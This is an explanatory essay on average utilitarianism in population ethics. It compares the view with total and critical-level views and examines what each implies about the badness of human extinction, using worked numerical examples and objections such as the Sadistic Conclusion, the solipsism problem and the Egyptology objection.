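# Average utilitarianism, human extinction and the size of the future

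## What the average view says and why anyone holds it

Average utilitarianism is a position in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. It holds that one outcome is better than another if the people in it have better lives on average. Its main rival, total utilitarianism, adds up welfare, so an extra happy life makes the world better as long as nobody else loses by it. The two views always agree when the population is fixed. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, noticed that our actions also affect how many people there will be, and that the two views then often rank outcomes differently. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) recounts that Sidgwick sided with the total view. Human extinction is the extreme case of a change in numbers, because it would prevent every life that might have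 come afterwards.

### Welfare, value and duty

Most of the literature uses lifetime welfare, meaning how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. A life above zero is worth living, a life at zero is neutral, and a life below zero is bad for the person who lives it. A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists, how many exist and how well they live. In *Population axiology*, Greaves calls these outcomes "timeless" because each one covers the whole history of the universe, including everyone who is ever born.

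The average view is a theory about which outcomes are better or worse, and it leaves open what we must do. Someone can think that a world with one more happy child would be better and still deny that anyone has a duty to have that child. Someone can also think that killing is wrong even when it would improve the outcome. Greaves points out that people who limit the pursuit of the good in such ways still need some account of what the good is.

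Suppose that *n* people ever live, with lifetime welfare w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, and call the average of these numbers *W*. Three views then assign the following values to the world:

- Total view: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, which equals *n* × *W*.
- Average view: (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / *n*, which equals *W*.
- Critical-level view: (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), which equals *n* × (*W* − c).

The *c* in the last formula is a fixed level, which defenders of the critical-level view usually set somewhat above zero. A life between zero and *c* is good for the person who lives it but makes the world worse. If *c* is zero, the view is the same as the total view.

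*Population Ethics*, an introductory survey, compares 100 people at welfare 10 with 200 people at welfare 5. Both groups have a total welfare of 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view. If the larger group's welfare is raised to 6 per person, its total becomes 1,200 and it is better on the total view. The smaller group is still better on the average view, because its average is 10 rather than 6. On the critical-level view, the larger group is better if the critical level *c* is below 2, the smaller group is better if *c* is above 2, and the two are equally good if *c* is 2.

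The average view's ranking of populations doesn't depend on where we set the zero point of welfare. Go back to the original pair and add one unit to every life, as if we had put the neutral level one unit too high. The totals become 1,100 and 1,200, which breaks the tie, but the averages become 11 and 6, which keeps their order. Comparing averages requires only what Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, calls an interval scale, which has an arbitrary zero, as the Celsius scale does. So on the average view, whether a new life is worth living doesn't directly determine whether it improves the world. Adding a life of welfare *w* to *n* existing lives with average welfare *W* changes the average by (*w* − *W*) / (*n* + 1). The new life therefore raises the average only if *w* is greater than *W*, and its effect shrinks as the population grows.

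### Reasons for averaging

The main attraction of the average view is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit formulated in 1984. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people whose lives all go extremely well, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living" (original wording, given in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). The total view implies this conclusion. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and any population of more than a trillion people at welfare 1 has a higher total. On the average view, a population at welfare 1 is worse than the ten billion, however large it is.

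How much this counts for depends on how bad the Repugnant Conclusion is. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts it because he thinks even comfortable modern lives may be only slightly above neutral, in which case a world of such lives would not be repugnant. Arrhenius replies that this would show only where our own lives fall on the scale, and that the comparison would still be between very good lives and barely good ones. That reply seems right, but another worry is harder to dismiss. *Population Ethics* lists several reasons to distrust our intuitions here, including that people are bad at grasping how very many small amounts add up.

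The average view also implies what Arrhenius describes as a Reversed Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with very high welfare, a single person with slightly higher welfare would be a better population. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, replies that such a one-person population could not exist. He argues that humans are social animals and castaways do not live well, and that below some size (he cites an estimate of 100 million) a modern civilisation could not sustain itself and living standards would drop. This is a fair answer if the average view is meant to guide population policy, but it does not affect the ranking itself, because the example stipulates that the lone person's life goes better.

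An argument from self-interest also leads to the average. It uses the veil of ignorance, a device that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Imagine someone choosing between societies who knows how well each member fares but not which member she will be. If she has an equal chance of being any of the *n* members, her expected welfare is w₁/*n* + w₂/*n* + … + wₙ/*n*, and that is the average. Offered 100 people at 10 or 200 people at 6, she takes the 100. (Rawls himself thought she would look to the position of the worst off instead.)

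The argument leads to the average view only because it assumes that she will exist whichever society she picks. Suppose instead that 1,000 possible people stand behind the veil, and that never existing counts as zero. Her chance of existing is then 10% with the smaller society and 20% with the larger, so her expected welfare is 1 and 1.2 respectively. She therefore picks the larger society, which is also the better one on the total view. John Q regards this setup as hopeless, because the people who might have existed form an infinite set. That may be right, but a defender of the total view still has no reason to grant that she is certain to exist in either society.

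He has another argument, about a couple deciding whether to have a child. If the child is born, it counts equally with everyone else in the family. If it is not, only the existing members count, and it would be nonsense to give weight to a child who does not exist. So if everyone would be better off without the birth, the couple should not have the child. But in this example the birth makes the existing members worse off, so someone who cared only about them would reach the same verdict. The example therefore gives no special support to averaging.

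Grill gives what may be the most sympathetic account of the view's appeal. A population can have an enormous total because its members are flourishing or just because there are very many of them, but if its average is very high, many of them must have excellent lives. The average describes the population as a whole while still reflecting how individuals fare, although it does not measure inequality.

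Economists are used to thinking in averages because many of their measures, such as income per head, are per person. Arrhenius called the average view the most popular theory among welfare economists, and economic models often include it as an option. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) weight the welfare of each future period by population size raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 counts every person fully, which they call "Benthamite" after Jeremy Bentham, and a power of 0 counts only the average in each period, which they call "Millian" after John Stuart Mill. If the population grows by 1% a year, the Benthamite version gives the period a century from now about 2.7 times the weight of the present, while the Millian version gives the two equal weight, before any discount for the risk of extinction. The popularity of such models is weak evidence for the ethics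 behind them. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a critical reply to Grill, attributes economists' use of per-period averages at least partly to convenience and tradition.

Few philosophers defend the average view. Those usually listed as its defenders are the ecologist Garrett Hardin, Harsanyi and Michael Pressman. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, Pressman (2015) concedes that there is a near consensus for rejecting the view as absurd, but argues that we should endorse it anyway, in a field where every theory seems to have unpalatable implications. Greaves supports this last point with a survey of impossibility theorems, which prove that no population axiology can satisfy all of various sets of plausible conditions. A single unpalatable implication is therefore not enough to refute the average view. But defenders of any rival view can appeal to the same theorems, so they give no particular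 reason to favour averaging.

Scholars disagree about whether Mill belongs on the list, despite the economists' label. Sikora (1975), in *Utilitarianism*, saw "considerable grounds" for thinking that Mill accepted the average principle, and added that Rawls, Nicholas Rescher and C. D. Broad thought it superior to the classical principle. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, listed Mill among the classical utilitarians who arguably endorsed the total view.

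### Which average?

"The average" is ambiguous. A classical utilitarian can sum happiness over people and over times in either order and get the same result. If a theory averages at either step, the order matters. Hurka's *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982) distinguishes six theories that cover all the people and times in human history. They differ in whether they sum or average across people, whether they sum or average across times, and which step comes first. The paper also mentions theories that cover only the future.

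Three versions matter for what follows. The first averages lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives, including the dead. The second averages over present and future lives only. The third takes the average at each time and adds up these averages over all of history. Grill defends a form of the third that assigns each life to the year of its birth.

They can disagree about ordinary choices. Suppose a past generation of 100 people had lifetime welfare 20, the present generation of 100 people has welfare 8, and we can choose between three sizes for the next generation, which will be the last.

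| Next generation | Average over all lives | Average over present and future lives | Sum of the three generations' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people at 11 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 39 |
| 100 people at 12 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 40 |
| 400 people at 11 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 39 |

A different generation is best under each version. With the dead included, the average before anyone new arrives is 14, so every new life lowers it and the smallest generation does the least harm. Without the dead, the average starts at 8, so new lives raise it and the largest generation is best. Under the sum of averages, the size of a generation doesn't matter, and the generation of 100 people at 12 is best.

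If we average only over present and future lives, people drop out of the calculation when they die. The value of the same history then changes depending on when we evaluate it, and two histories can swap places in the ranking just because time has passed. That fits badly with the idea of ranking whole histories. From here on, "the average view" means the view that ranks histories by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives.

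### Would the early death of unhappy people be an improvement?

Taking a below-average number out of a list raises the list's average, so critics have often concluded that the average view favours the death of people who are less happy than most. Wolff's *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism*, for example, mentions executing the relatively miserable as a way to increase average happiness.

The conclusion does follow if we average momentary welfare, or how well people are doing at a given time. Hurka imagines a world where one person enjoys 900 units of happiness a year and everyone else enjoys 1,000, on a scale where the best lives today reach 10. The average is a little under 1,000 while that person is alive and exactly 1,000 afterward. If we add up the averages at each moment, the outcome is better the sooner this person dies, even though they are ninety times as happy as the happiest people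 today.

Hurka argued in a later article, quoted in the blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), that principles about population need other principles beside them, including constraints against taking life. Such a constraint would forbid killing the 900-unit person even if the death raised the average, but the average view would still rank the resulting world as better. Grill restates the objection with a death from natural causes. The average view implies that this death would also make the world better, which is hard to believe.

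Averaging lifetime welfare gives a better answer. Suppose the person would live 80 years at 900 units a year, for a lifetime total of 72,000. Death at 40 cuts this to 36,000. The person has still lived, so the number of lives stays the same while total welfare falls by 36,000. The average therefore falls, and the early death makes the world worse. But if the rest of someone's life would contain more bad than good, an earlier death raises that person's lifetime welfare and the average with it. Grill observes that it is quite intuitive that the earlier death is better in such a case, which does not mean that anyone should bring it about. The answer is also less secure for theories that leave out the past, some of which, Hurka notes, do require killing below-average people.

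The lifetime version still faces a theoretical difficulty. It escapes the objection because it sums welfare within a life and averages only between lives, and Hurka asks what justifies treating times and people so differently. Averaging within lives as well would be more uniform, but it would bring the problem back in another form. A person who has enjoyed 1,000 units of welfare a year and can expect only 900 from now on would do better to die today, because the extra years would lower their life's average. Grill is not responding to Hurka's question, but he provides some grounds for the unequal treatment. He doubts that momentary welfare is a meaningful notion, since goods such as friendships and accomplishments do not divide neatly into moments. If what matters is how a whole life goes, it is natural to average over lives. A strict hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure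 from one moment to the next, will find this less persuasive.

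## How bad extinction is on the average view

To judge how bad extinction would be, we can compare two histories with the same past, one in which humanity dies out now and one in which it continues. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, frames the question this way and separates it from whether human history as a whole has been worth it. Suppose for now that the people alive today have equally good lives in both histories, so the only difference is whether anyone comes after them.

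### The loss from extinction

Let *P* be the number of people who have lived so far, including everyone alive today, and let *a* be their average welfare. If humanity survives, another *F* people will live, with average welfare *b*. The average over all of history is then (*aP* + *bF*) / (*P* + *F*), whereas with extinction it stays at *a*. Subtracting *a* gives the change that survival makes:

(b − a) × F / (P + F)

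The fraction *F* / (*P* + *F*) is the share of all human lives that lie in the future. This share is always below 1, so survival cannot change the average by more than the difference between *b* and *a*, however many people are still to come. The change reaches half of that limit when *F* equals *P*. On the total view, survival adds *b* × *F*, which grows without limit as *F* grows.

About 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) humans have lived so far. The table shows what survival adds for three sizes of the future, with *P* set to this number and *a* set to 1.

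| Future lives (*F*) | Total view, *b* = 2 | Average view, *b* = 2 | Average view, *b* = 3 | Average view, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 0.909 | 1.818 | −0.455 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.999999 | 1.999998 | just above −0.5 |

Between the second row and the third, the total view's gain grows 100,000-fold and the average view's gain (with *b* = 2) grows by about 10%. The same figures apply to a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. If one cut the future from 10¹⁷ lives to 10¹² without making the remaining lives any worse, the future would lose 99.999% of its value on the total view and about a tenth of a unit on the average view.

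The quality of future lives matters much more. Raising *b* from 2 to 3 doubles the gain from survival on the average view at every population size, but increases it by only half on the total view.

If *b* is 0.5, every future life is still worth living, but survival with 10¹² future people lowers the average from 1 to about 0.545. Extinction would therefore be better on the average view, even though it would prevent a trillion good lives and no bad ones. This conclusion is hard to accept, even if it only ranks outcomes.

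Whether the future resembles the *b* = 2 column or the *b* = 0.5 column is partly an empirical question. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Toby Ord (2017) note that living standards have improved over the centuries. Even if they stopped improving today, further generations at the present level would keep raising the average over all of history. That is a reason to think *b* is greater than *a* among humans, though counting past animals or possible aliens could change the comparison.

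### Broome's remark

The best-known statement of the contrast is in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) by the philosopher John Broome, then an economist. In its fourth chapter, *Aggregating Wellbeing*, he wrote of the total and average theories that "where they differ most is over extinction". If warming wiped out humanity, the loss on the total view would be all the welfare of the people who would otherwise have lived, so even a slight chance of extinction might dominate our thinking about climate change. On at least some versions of the average view, he thought, extinction might not be very bad at all, because it might not much affect the average welfare of the people who do live, and the chance of it could then carry negligible weight.

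By the formula, Broome is right if future people would fare about as well as past people, since *b* − *a* is then close to zero and so is the loss. If they would fare twice as well, extinction prevents the average from nearly doubling, so the loss is not negligible. Broome was also right to limit his claim to "some versions". The sum-of-averages view, for example, counts replacing a long, prosperous future with an empty one as a great loss, as *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* points out.

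Broome (2013) later explained in *A Small Chance of Disaster* why so much depends on the people who would never exist. If climate change has a one in a hundred chance of killing billions of people, the expected number of deaths is in the tens of millions, about as many as he expected from the climate change that is likely to happen anyway. So if the catastrophe should dominate our decisions, the expected deaths can't be the reason. The obvious candidate is the tens of trillions of people, on a conservative estimate, whose existence it would prevent.

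If there are 10¹³ future lives, they make up 99% of all human lives, so on the average view a million times as many could increase the effect of survival by only about 1%. If *b* equals *a*, the absence of future people doesn't change the average, and extinction lowers it only by harming the living. Suppose a catastrophe kills 8 billion people halfway through lives that would have had welfare 1, leaving each with 0.5. This removes 4 billion units of welfare, so the average over the 10¹¹ people who have ever lived falls from 1 to 0.96.

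A gain of 2 × 10¹² in total welfare and a gain of 0.909 in average welfare are on different scales, and neither theory includes a way to convert one into the other. So none of this shows that extinction is a bigger loss on the total view in absolute terms, although Greaves and Ord say that humanity's continuation is, other things being equal, a matter of "relative indifference" on the average view. We can still compare how each gain depends on the facts.

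Someone who is unsure which theory is true does need a rate of exchange between them. Greaves and Ord study a person who weights each theory's evaluation by her credence in it. They argue that as populations grow, the total view (or a critical-level view) eventually determines her choice, even if she gives it very little credence. In the earlier case, where *b* is 0.5 and *F* is 10¹⁷, suppose she has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, and treats one unit of average welfare as worth 10¹¹ units of total welfare. The total view then contributes about 5 × 10¹⁴ in favour of survival and the average view about 5 × 10¹⁰ against it, so survival wins by a factor of 10,000. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would take this as an objection to the weighting method.

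### When we don't know how many people there will be

The usual way to extend the average view to uncertain choices is to maximize the expected average. We multiply the average welfare in each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and add up the results.

Uncertainty about the length of the future makes little difference to how bad extinction itself is on the average view. If 10¹² and 10¹⁷ future lives are equally likely and *b* is 2, survival raises the expected average by about 0.95, and both possibilities contribute substantially to that gain. On the total view, the expected gain is about 10¹⁷, and almost all of it comes from the larger future.

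A benefit of a fixed size, by contrast, counts for more if fewer individuals ever live. One extra unit of welfare for one person raises the average by 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of individuals who ever live, so hypotheses on which *N* is small get most of the weight. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, imagines an averager who has 1% credence that the universe will only ever contain 10²⁰ individuals with welfare, and 99% credence that it will contain 10⁵⁰. The benefit matters 10³⁰ times more on the first hypothesis. After adjusting for her credences, it still matters about 10²⁸ times more, so she should choose almost as if the first hypothesis were certain, although she is nearly sure it is false.

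Tarsney adds that this is complicated if we could also affect far more individuals under the larger hypothesis, or if we can influence how many there will be. Preventing extinction does both, and its effect on the average does not shrink as *F* grows, so it avoids the distortion that affects ordinary good deeds.

### The solipsism problem

The smallest possible population is one, as in solipsism, the hypothesis that only I exist and everybody else is a figment of my imagination. Tarsney thinks it would be unreasonable to give this a probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹). He argues that we should leave at least a 10% chance that our ordinary picture of the world is fundamentally wrong, and that at least a tenth of that should go to alternatives people have already thought of. Solipsism is one of these, and there aren't thousands or millions of others that are about as plausible.

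He then introduces Ava, an averager who gives solipsism a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹. She believes that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ individuals in all, including past mammals. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others.

- Helping the others adds a million units. If they exist, the average rises by 10⁶ / 10¹⁸, or 10⁻¹², and the expected gain is almost exactly that.
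- Helping herself raises the average by only 10⁻¹⁸ if others exist, but by a full unit if they don't. The expected gain is about 10⁻⁹.

The selfish option has a thousand times the expected value, even though Ava is almost certain that the other option does a million times more good. She should be selfish if her credence in solipsism is above roughly 10⁻¹². At a credence of 10⁻⁹, her own interests get a billion times the weight of anyone else's. Tarsney credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing the problem in a 2017 blog post.

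The strength of the argument depends on how many others there are. If only humans count and there will be about 10¹² of them, helping the others has an expected gain of 10⁻⁶ and easily beats the selfish option. An act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million also easily beats it, adding about 9 × 10⁻⁷ in the *b* = 2 example. But Ava's interests would still get about a thousand times the weight of a stranger's, which is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to be impartial.

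Tarsney argues that ignoring very small probabilities, though a natural response for an averager, has serious drawbacks and wouldn't solve the general problem. In the case of 10²⁰ and 10⁵⁰ individuals, the small population had a probability of 1%, and nobody thinks we should ignore every 1% risk.

Another option is to change the decision rule. Tarsney discusses Teruji Thomas's suggestion to divide the expected total welfare by the expected number of individuals. Under this rule, Ava should help the others, because the possibility that she is alone barely affects either number. But the rule can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose a fair coin decides between the outcomes below.

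| | Heads | Tails | Expected total / expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Second option | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

The second option has the higher average whichever way the coin lands, but Thomas's rule favours the first.

Thomas's rule also has the strange consequence that an averager who adopted it to avoid selfishness would be almost indifferent to a 50% chance of human extinction. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and 10¹⁷ future lives, the rule gives the world a value of 1.999999 if survival is certain. If there is a 50% chance of extinction, the expected total and the expected number both fall by nearly half, so the value is still 1.999998. Under the expected-average rule, the same risk lowers the value by half a unit.

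### The anthropic reply

A forum post, *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, keeps the expected-average rule but disputes Ava's credences. It relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, under which you reason from your own existence as though you were picked at random from all possible people. This makes hypotheses more probable in proportion to the number of people they contain. If Ava starts with a credence of 10⁻⁹ in solipsism and the alternative contains 10¹⁸ individuals, her credence in solipsism drops to about 10⁻²⁷. The selfish option then has an expected gain of about 10⁻¹⁸, against 10⁻¹² for helping the others. The size of the population cancels out, so discovering more individuals would not make her more selfish.

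The principle is controversial. The post's author concedes in the comments that it gives strange results, and cites Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In his example, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, since the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. The principle also seems to make it certain that there are infinitely many people, in which case nothing we do is likely to change the average.

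One commenter pointed out that the problem returns for anyone who isn't sure of the Self-Indication Assumption. Suppose Ava has 1% credence in a rival principle that leaves her credence in solipsism at 10⁻⁹. Her overall credence in solipsism is then about 10⁻¹¹, ten times what it takes to make her selfish. To avoid this, she would need to be more than about 99.9% confident in the Self-Indication Assumption.

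The reply also fails when we are uncertain how many people will come after us, which is the case where it would matter most for extinction. The assumption makes a larger future more probable at first. But we also know that we are among the first 10¹¹ or so humans, and a random person is less likely to be that early if the future is large. The two effects cancel, so our original credences stay the same. This is how the assumption defeats the doomsday argument, the argument that humanity will probably end soon because we are early. So an averager who accepts the assumption must still give extra weight to ordinary benefits in the case where humanity dies out early.

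Tarsney argues that average utilitarians must give up the view, find a special decision theory for it, or accept that the best way to improve the world is to be selfish. The anthropic reply partly avoids this problem, but it relies on a contested principle.

### Worse for everyone affected

Tarsney's argument needs extreme numbers or strange hypotheses. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, raise a problem for average utilitarianism using just two people and a fair coin. Bob exists whatever happens, but Ann exists only if the coin lands heads, in which case her welfare is 1 whichever option we choose.

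| | Heads | Tails | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
| Option B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under A and of 1 or 9 under B, so B is better for him. But A has the higher expected average, so maximizing the expected average means choosing against the interests of the only person the choice affects.

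This happens because Bob's welfare counts in full when he is alone but only half as much when Ann is there. Tarsney's argument relies on the same dilution, but here an averager can't attribute the result to tiny probabilities. She also can't reply that Ann's welfare is relevant, since it is the same under both options. The total view avoids the result, since the expected total is 5.5 for B and 4.5 for A.

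The paper is a draft dated October 2023 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Its example is simple enough to check by hand, and it reappears in a companion paper, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023). The companion paper considers an egalitarian who prefers A because it avoids the inequality between Ann at 1 and Bob at 9. This position is coherent, but a pure averager cannot hold it, because a pure averager cares about inequality only if it changes the average.

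The result counts against combining the average view with expected value, but it doesn't refute the view as a ranking of certain outcomes. A different rule might avoid the result. Gustafsson and Spears consider a rule that takes each possible person's expected welfare, given that the person exists, and averages it across people. But like Thomas's rule, it can rank one option above another whose average is higher however things turn out.

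The example applies naturally to extinction if Bob stands for the present generation and Ann for the people who will exist only if humanity survives. Survival and extinction are equally likely, and present people can choose either a large benefit that they get only if humanity survives or a smaller one that they get only if it dies out. Their choice affects neither the future people nor the chance of survival. They would be better off with the first, but an averager who maximizes the expected average may have to choose the second, because the larger benefit would be averaged over the future people too. With 10¹¹ people so far and 10¹² more to come if humanity survives, a given benefit counts for eleven times as much if humanity dies out.

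## The Sadistic Conclusion and the dependence on distant lives

The problems with solipsism and coin tosses arise only when we are unsure what will happen, so a different decision rule might remove them. Two older objections apply even when we know what will happen. First, the average view can rank creating miserable people above creating happy ones. Second, it makes the value of a new life, or of humanity's survival, depend on people who have nothing to do with us.

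### Why a bad life can be the better addition

Suppose ten people live at welfare 10. If we add one person at −1, the average falls to 99/11, or 9. If we add a hundred people at 5, it falls to 600/110, or about 5.5. So the average view ranks adding one bad life above adding a hundred good ones. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. It holds that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, when neither addition affects anyone else's welfare.

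The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As we add more people whose welfare is positive but below average, the average falls towards their level. One unhappy person hardly changes the average if the starting population is large. So with a large enough starting population, adding enough good but below-average lives always lowers the average more than adding a single bad one. In the example, three people at 5 lower the average more than one at −1, and the hundred at 5 lower it more than one at −39.

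Suppose 100 billion people have lived at an average welfare of 10. Either a last billion people will live at −5 before humanity dies out, or a trillion more people will live at 9. The first history has an average of about 9.85 and the second about 9.09, so the average view ranks the miserable ending above a trillion lives nearly as good as those before them. It would do so even if the last billion lived at −80. On the total view, the miserable ending subtracts 5 billion units of welfare and the long future adds 9 trillion.

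An averager can point out that neither addition counts as an improvement here, since immediate extinction would keep the average at 10, and that the view only ranks one loss as smaller than the other. But when the average is already negative, the view can count adding miserable lives as an improvement. Parfit described a world called Hell Three, where most people have lives much worse than nothing because sadistic tyrants make them suffer. The tyrants truthfully say that any children these people have will suffer slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children, which Parfit thought absurd.

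The same reasoning applies to extinction. If 100 billion people have lived at −10, a trillion more at −9 would raise the average to about −9.1. Survival would then be better than extinction, although it would add only lives not worth living.

### What the rival theories cost

The averager's best reply is Pressman's, that rival theories have bad implications too. Arrhenius proved one of the impossibility theorems that support it, using three conditions that he thinks any acceptable theory should meet:

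- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with barely good lives.

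Any theory that ranks all populations and meets these conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

To see why, suppose a theory meets the conditions and avoids all three conclusions. Let excellent lives be at 100 and barely good lives at 1, 2, 3 or 4. If we choose the sizes suitably, the theory must rank each of these populations at least as high as the next:

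1. A huge population with everyone at 2.
2. A population of the same size with some people at 100 and the rest at 1, and an average below 2. (Otherwise the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion follows.)
3. The same people at 100, plus one person slightly below zero. (Otherwise the Sadistic Conclusion follows.)
4. A population in which people at 4 replace the unhappy person and some of those at 100. (This is minimal non-extreme priority.)
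5. The remaining people at 100, plus a crowd at 3 that makes this population as large as the first.

In the last step, adding the crowd at 3 to the excellent lives can't be an improvement, because if it were, the Repugnant or Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion would follow. By the addition condition, adding the smaller group at 4 then can't be worse than adding the crowd. But everyone in the fifth population is better off than anyone in the first, so the fifth is better by dominance, which makes the ranking cyclic.

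The average view meets all three conditions and implies the Sadistic Conclusion, while the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views with a positive critical level also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. If the level is 2, adding one person at −1 lowers the total value by 3 and adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it by 100, so adding the bad life is better. These views also imply what Arrhenius calls the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of people with bad lives there is a worse one in which everyone's life is good. With the level at 2, a billion people at −100 are better than 103 billion at 1. The average view avoids the strong version, because a population of good lives always has a higher average than a population of bad ones.

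So the Sadistic Conclusion alone is not a decisive reason to prefer a critical-level view to the average view. But averagers can't defend their view's implication in Hell Three by saying that all other views must accept it too. On the total view and on critical-level views with a positive level, adding bad lives always makes the world worse, and a theory can accept this without contradicting the theorem.

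Grill concedes the point and proposes that we average only over future lives with positive welfare and value bad lives in some other way. That would deal with Hell Three if bad lives always counted against an outcome. But adding good lives below the average would still make things worse, and adding enough of them could be worse than adding one slightly bad life. According to Tarsney and Thomas, Franz and Spears have shown that, under modest assumptions, any view on which adding good lives can make things worse faces a similar sadistic conclusion.

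### Repugnant additions

Average utilitarians accept these implications largely to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that the average view avoids it only because the usual definition compares whole populations. Real choices always leave some lives unaffected, at least those of the dead, and Spears and Budolfson see no moral reason to exclude such cases.

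Suppose 100 trillion lives at welfare 0 exist whatever we do. We can add either ten billion people at 100 or two trillion people at 1. The excellent lives would raise the average to about 0.01 and the barely good ones to about 0.02, so on the average view it is better to add the barely good ones. Even if we also added a billion people at −100 to the second option, it would still have the higher average.

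Sometimes the average view does worse here than the total view. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, consider adding neutral lives. If the 100 trillion existing lives have a welfare of −1, adding ten billion people at 100 raises the average to about −0.990, but adding two trillion people at 0 raises it to about −0.980. The average view therefore favours the neutral lives, while the total view favours the excellent ones because they add a trillion units of welfare.

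Spears and Budolfson conclude that avoiding repugnance shouldn't be a test of theories, because every plausible theory fails it in some form. An averager could answer that the original conclusion is worse because it ranks a world of barely good lives above a world of flourishing, whereas both worlds here are dismal, with almost all lives at 0. I think that's a real difference, but it relies on letting the existing lives determine which new lives are worth adding.

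### The Egyptology objection

Jeff McMahan raised this dependence as an objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it its standard example in 1984. It runs as follows:

1. On the average view, a new life makes the world better if its welfare is above the average of all other lives, and worse if it is below.
2. That average depends partly on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how well they lived.
3. So a discovery about ancient Egypt could show that a child's birth makes the world worse rather than better, even though it tells us nothing new about the child or anyone the child will affect.
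4. But the welfare of the ancient Egyptians is irrelevant to whether it is better for the child to be born.
5. So the average view is false.

The first two premises follow from average utilitarianism and the third follows from those two, so an average utilitarian has to reject the fourth. As Parfit put it, "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

Replacing the child with the whole human future makes the fourth premise no easier to reject. Suppose a trillion future people would live at 5, and historians estimate that the 100 billion people so far averaged 4.8. Survival would then raise the average by about 0.18. If new evidence moved the estimate to 5.2, survival would lower it by the same amount, and extinction would become the better outcome. (This again assumes that extinction wouldn't harm the living.)

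The irrelevant lives needn't be on Earth. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) imagines world leaders who decide to fund an asteroid defence, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from a region of space we can't reach planted life on Earth, and that long ago many of those people had really great lives. The leaders conclude that the defence matters much less because the universe already contains so much value. Beckstead finds this unreasonable.

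On the average view, the discovery could even make humanity's survival bad. In the earlier case of 100 billion past lives at 1 and a trillion future lives at 2, survival raised the average by 0.909. With 100 trillion aliens at 1 as well, the gain shrinks to about 0.01. The value of helping people alive today also shrinks, so the asteroid defence need not lose its priority. But if the aliens lived at 3, survival would *lower* the average by about 0.01, and the leaders would have a reason to hope that the asteroid hits.

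Distant agents can also manipulate averagers. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an averager and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy holds the total view. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives whose welfare is near zero, and send us proof. The average is now close to zero, so almost any life worth living raises it, and we start acting as the total view recommends. Tarsney and Thomas give this objection little weight, since nearly every agent can be exploited somehow.

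### How much of the past should be irrelevant?

The objection rests on separability, which in its full form is the principle that adding the same lives to two populations doesn't change their ranking. The average view violates this principle. It ranks a hundred people at 5 above one person at −1, but if ten people at 10 are added to both populations, the ranking reverses. This is the same example used for the Sadistic Conclusion, so both objections stem from the violation of separability.

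Combined with some standard assumptions (for instance, that it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, and that all populations are comparable), full separability leads to theories that add up a value for each life, such as the total and critical-level views. Anyone who accepts it because of the Egyptian example therefore rules out many other theories too.

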